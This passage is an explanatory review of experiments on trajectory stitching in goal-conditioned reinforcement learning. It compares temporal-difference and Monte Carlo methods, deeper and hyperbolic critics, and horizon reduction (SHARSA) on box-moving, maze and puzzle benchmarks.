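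Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in their box-moving world. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box or put one down, so it never gets stuck. Because positions are discrete, the researchers can check exactly whether an agent has visited the same state twice. The world can still be large, with more than a million arrangements of eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid.

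They tested three methods, with five training runs each. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network. C-learning trains a classifier to predict whether a given state will occur after the current one. CRL is the contrastive method from OGBench and uses Monte Carlo estimates. They tested both temporal-difference (TD) and Monte Carlo versions of DQN and C-learning. In most experiments, the critic, the network that estimates values, had two layers of 256 units, and the agent chose its actions directly from the critic's estimates.

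In the Quarters test, the agent practises moving boxes to an adjacent quarter of the board and then has to move them to the diagonally opposite one. With one box on a 6 × 6 grid, the TD version of DQN succeeded almost every time in both practice and the test. CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning did far worse in the test than in practice, as the classical account of stitching predicts. With more boxes, only DQN still succeeded at a meaningful rate, and with four boxes its success rate also fell to 0%.

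Results differed in the Few-to-Many test, where some boxes start on their targets during training but none do in the test. With three boxes on a 5 × 5 grid, one of which started in place during training, TD DQN performed almost as well in the test as in training. The Monte Carlo methods did only slightly worse in the test, except for Monte Carlo DQN, which did poorly, probably because it explored badly. CRL also did well at moving four boxes after training with three. The gap between training and test performance grew for every method as more boxes started in place during training.

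Monte Carlo methods can therefore solve some start-goal pairs that were absent from their training data, but Few-to-Many may be an easier kind of stitching than Quarters. In Few-to-Many, boxes and targets can be anywhere on the board, so training covers every kind of journey from a box to a target, and only the number of journeys per task is new. A network could succeed with a rule such as "carry a loose box to an empty target". Once it has placed the first box, the remaining task is one that training covered. In Quarters, training never includes a journey between diagonally opposite quarters, so the network has to produce a new kind of journey.

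### Why four boxes defeated TD learning

With a single box, a diagonal trip can stay within familiar positions because the box has been in every quarter during training. With several boxes, carrying one ahead of the others can create an arrangement that did not appear in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found more of these arrangements among the failures as the number of boxes grew.

Coverage shrinks quickly as boxes are added. Suppose that in practice the boxes never leave the two quarters that each task involves. By a rough count across all tasks, one box can then appear in all 36 positions on the board, but four boxes can appear in only 11,736 of 58,905 arrangements, or about 20%.

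TD learning passes values along moves the agent has made, so it can't pass any to an arrangement that no trajectory contains. The 0% score is therefore weak evidence about whether TD learning can join trajectories, but better evidence of a practical problem, since efficient solutions often pass through new arrangements. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest keeping agents closer to the states they trained on, much as offline methods keep them close to recorded actions.

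### What a larger critic changed

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then tried a critic with eight layers of 1,024 units. Test success rose and the gap between training and test success narrowed for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning gained the most. They conclude that the critic's size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The comparison of critic sizes covered only Few-to-Many, where Monte Carlo methods were already doing well. TD learning had its clear advantage in Quarters with one box, and no experiment tested whether a larger critic would close the gap there. Size also may not explain the whole gain, because the larger critic had a different activation function and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that information can pass through many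 layers.

These agents also learned online. Each collected 500 million transitions, 500 times as many as a typical OGBench dataset holds, and its actions stayed about as random as an even choice among three of the six available. An agent with a better critic collects better data, so the small and large critics did not learn from the same experience. The finding about unfamiliar states is the most likely to apply to fixed datasets, and such states should cause more trouble offline because the agent cannot practise in them. The benefit of a larger critic is less certain to carry over.

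### Deeper networks, online and offline

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive RL (CRL) agents online with networks of 4 to 64 layers, and up to 1,024 in one maze. In a large ant maze, going from 4 to 64 layers raised the time spent near the goal from 61 to 441 steps out of 1,000. The temporal-difference methods they tried gained nothing beyond four layers. In May 2026, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* still described CRL as the main goal-conditioned method that consistently improves with depth.

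To test stitching, Wang and colleagues trained an ant in a U-shaped maze only on goals within 3 units of its starting point. They then tested it on three goals on the other side of the wall, the nearest 4 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest goal, agents with 16 layers had moderate success, and agents with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest one. The researchers call this partial stitching. CRL does not pass values between trajectories, so the improvement must have come from what the networks learned about the maze or from better exploration.

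In a related maze, the values from a 4-layer critic seemed to depend on straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while a 64-layer critic gave high values along the actual route. However, the 3-unit limit applied to the ant's goals, and CRL learns from the states the ant later reached. An ant that went beyond that limit could therefore have added longer trips to its own training data.

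Another experiment separated the effect of network size from the effect of the data. One agent, the collector, explored the environment, while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments when the collector was also deep, but both learners did poorly when the collector had 4 layers. A deeper network learned more from good data but could not make up for what poor data lacked.

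This is closer to offline learning, although the collector kept improving its data throughout. On OGBench's fixed datasets, the benefit of depth mostly disappeared. CRL's performance fell sharply in two of three environments as depth rose from 4 to 64 layers, and improved slightly on the medium ant maze's stitch data. Enlarging only the critic did not help, and neither did giving QRL a deeper network on the giant ball maze's stitch data.

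The exception was goal-conditioned cloning, which improved with depth on the stitch data for the medium ant maze. Cloning may already have relied on rules that suit most of the test goals in that maze, and a deeper network may just learn those rules better.

Wang and colleagues leave offline scaling as an open problem. One plausible reason it differs from online scaling is that an online agent tests its own mistakes. If the critic overrates a turn, the online agent takes it and learns where it leads, whereas an offline agent can learn only from the log.

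### Changing the geometry instead of the size

Changing the geometry of a critic's representations, as well as adding depth, can also help it follow the shape of a maze. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeats the U-maze test with critics that place states in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from a point. Agents with these critics stayed at the goal longer on average than ordinary agents at every depth. With 16 layers, they beat the average of ordinary agents with 64. Average gains flattened beyond 16 layers for both kinds. The test goals are close to the start in a straight line but far away through the maze, and the hyperbolic critics ranked such goals by route length more reliably.

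Quasimetric networks build in a different geometric constraint, the triangle inequality. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared CRL with CMD, a contrastive method that uses a quasimetric distance, on Few-to-Many with three boxes. CMD learned more slowly, succeeded less often and had a wider gap between training and test performance. The researchers attribute this to needless complexity, because the network allows distances to differ by direction while every trip in the box world takes equally long both ways.

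This explanation looks incomplete because QRL scored highest among Park and colleagues' OGBench baselines on stitch data in the ordinary ball mazes, where a trip also takes about the same time in both directions.

The difference is more likely due to the training objective. QRL learns distances from steps in every log, whereas CMD learns from states that came later in the same trajectory and relies on the form of the network to connect different trajectories.

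The kind of state may matter too. *MSPR* (2026) reports that QRL beat the paper's own method by 80 to 58 on the medium ball maze's stitch data, and attributes this to the maze being purely geometric, which suits QRL's quasimetric. Arrangements of boxes have no such simple geometry. In mazes with random teleporters, which a fixed distance describes poorly, QRL scored only 9 on stitch data, compared with 44 for GCIVL.

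Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches and found that depth also helped CMD-1 in some tasks, but the combination did poorly in one of the longer ant mazes.

### A billion recorded transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, instead enlarged fixed datasets, generating up to a billion transitions for each of four OGBench tasks: the giant maze with the humanoid, two large button puzzles and a new task with eight cubes. To separate decision-making from perception, they gave the agents only the relevant parts of each goal, such as cube positions.

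More data did little to improve SAC+BC, a TD method that penalises departures from recorded actions. On the 4 × 5 puzzle, it scored 17% with a million transitions, 19% with both 10 million and 100 million, and 16% with a billion. It solved one of the five goals on most attempts and never solved the other four. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times as large as the original, took eight days to train and still did not master the tasks. The researchers also tried transformers, larger batches and longer training, but nothing helped as consistently as shortening the horizon.

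They traced the problem to errors that build up as TD learning passes values backwards. Suppose each update adds an error b in the same direction. If an update spans n steps, the error at a distance of H steps from the goal is roughly

$$\frac{H}{n}\,b$$

At 4,096 steps from the goal, one-step updates would give an error of 4,096b and 64-step updates an error of 64b.

Park and colleagues compared one-step and 64-step DQN on a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The dataset for one-step DQN covered every state and action evenly, but its performance still fell faster than that of 64-step DQN as the lock got longer, and its value estimates were much less accurate. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and a larger network gave little or no improvement. Full coverage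 is therefore not enough for one-step TD learning to connect a very long chain of moves.

Their own method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy. A high-level policy trained by behavioural cloning proposes 32 subgoals, a value function picks the best, and a low-level policy, also trained by cloning, chooses actions to reach it. Each value update spans 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent after training on 100 million transitions. "Long-step TD" is SAC+BC with updates of the same length as SHARSA's.

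| Task | One-step TD | Long-step TD | Flat cloning | Two-level cloning | HIQL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 8 | 36 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 buttons | 19 | 71 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 96 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 buttons | 14 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 64 |

SHARSA still uses TD learning, because each update includes the estimated value of the state at the end of the segment. These results are evidence against using long chains of small updates, but they don't show that stitching is possible without any TD learning.

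In the humanoid maze, after a million training updates with a billion transitions, long-step TD scored 82 and one-step TD scored 5. CRL scored 62, although its runs varied widely. The recordings are 4,000 steps long and the longest test trips take about 3,000, so this task tests long horizons much more than stitching.

The puzzle results also give an indication of how much SHARSA generalised. Park and colleagues' largest datasets for the robot arm contain about ten million separate actions such as button presses, so a dataset of ten million transitions would contain about 100,000. A 4 × 5 puzzle has just over a million patterns, and the smaller dataset can show at most about a tenth of them. SHARSA scored 0 after training on a million transitions but 95% after training on ten million, which suggests that it coped with many patterns it had not seen.

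Eight cubes are harder to cover because they could form about five billion arrangements even if the table had only 20 places for them. SHARSA's score fell from 36 to 21 when the dataset grew from 100 million to a billion transitions, and most of its successes came from one goal. Park and colleagues showed that data from the same program was sufficient for two cubes, but not that it was sufficient for eight. Poor coverage may explain as much of the failure as the long horizon does.

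Park and colleagues acknowledge that longer updates assume that the recorded segments are near-optimal. This assumption is why two-step updates missed the turn at the square in the five-state example. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data in simple deterministic environments.

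Some methods, such as VAST, avoid choosing a single segment length. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another, GITA, which trains one value function on many segment lengths and gives more weight to those that suit each state and goal.

### Which kinds of scaling help

More data helps when it adds variety, as it did for Clark and Shkurti's U-Net but not for Ghugare and colleagues' Decision Transformer. Random button presses also keep producing new patterns, but only methods with shorter horizons used them well.

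A larger network helps when the task has regularities it can learn. In both Few-to-Many and the combination lock, a model can stay within the support of the training data, yet a larger network helped only in Few-to-Many. Carrying one box to a target is much like carrying another, but the correct actions in the lock are random, so learning one doesn't help predict the next. Most real tasks fall between these two. For example, the correct turn towards a hospital is often the same on neighbouring streets, but a river or a one-way system can change it.

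Whether a deeper policy or a deeper critic helps more can depend on the task. In Wang and colleagues' online tests, deepening the policy helped more in a large ant maze, but the reverse was true when a robot arm had to push an object. A finding about one network may therefore not apply to the other, and Decision Transformer has no critic to enlarge.

These experiments don't show whether a larger network can replace TD learning on a fixed dataset. Quarters with one box would be a good test, because the agent can stay in familiar states and small Monte Carlo critics fail there. Researchers could train small and large critics on the same recorded trajectories, once with TD and once with Monte Carlo learning. If the large Monte Carlo critic solved the diagonal task, that would be strong evidence that stitching comes with scale.
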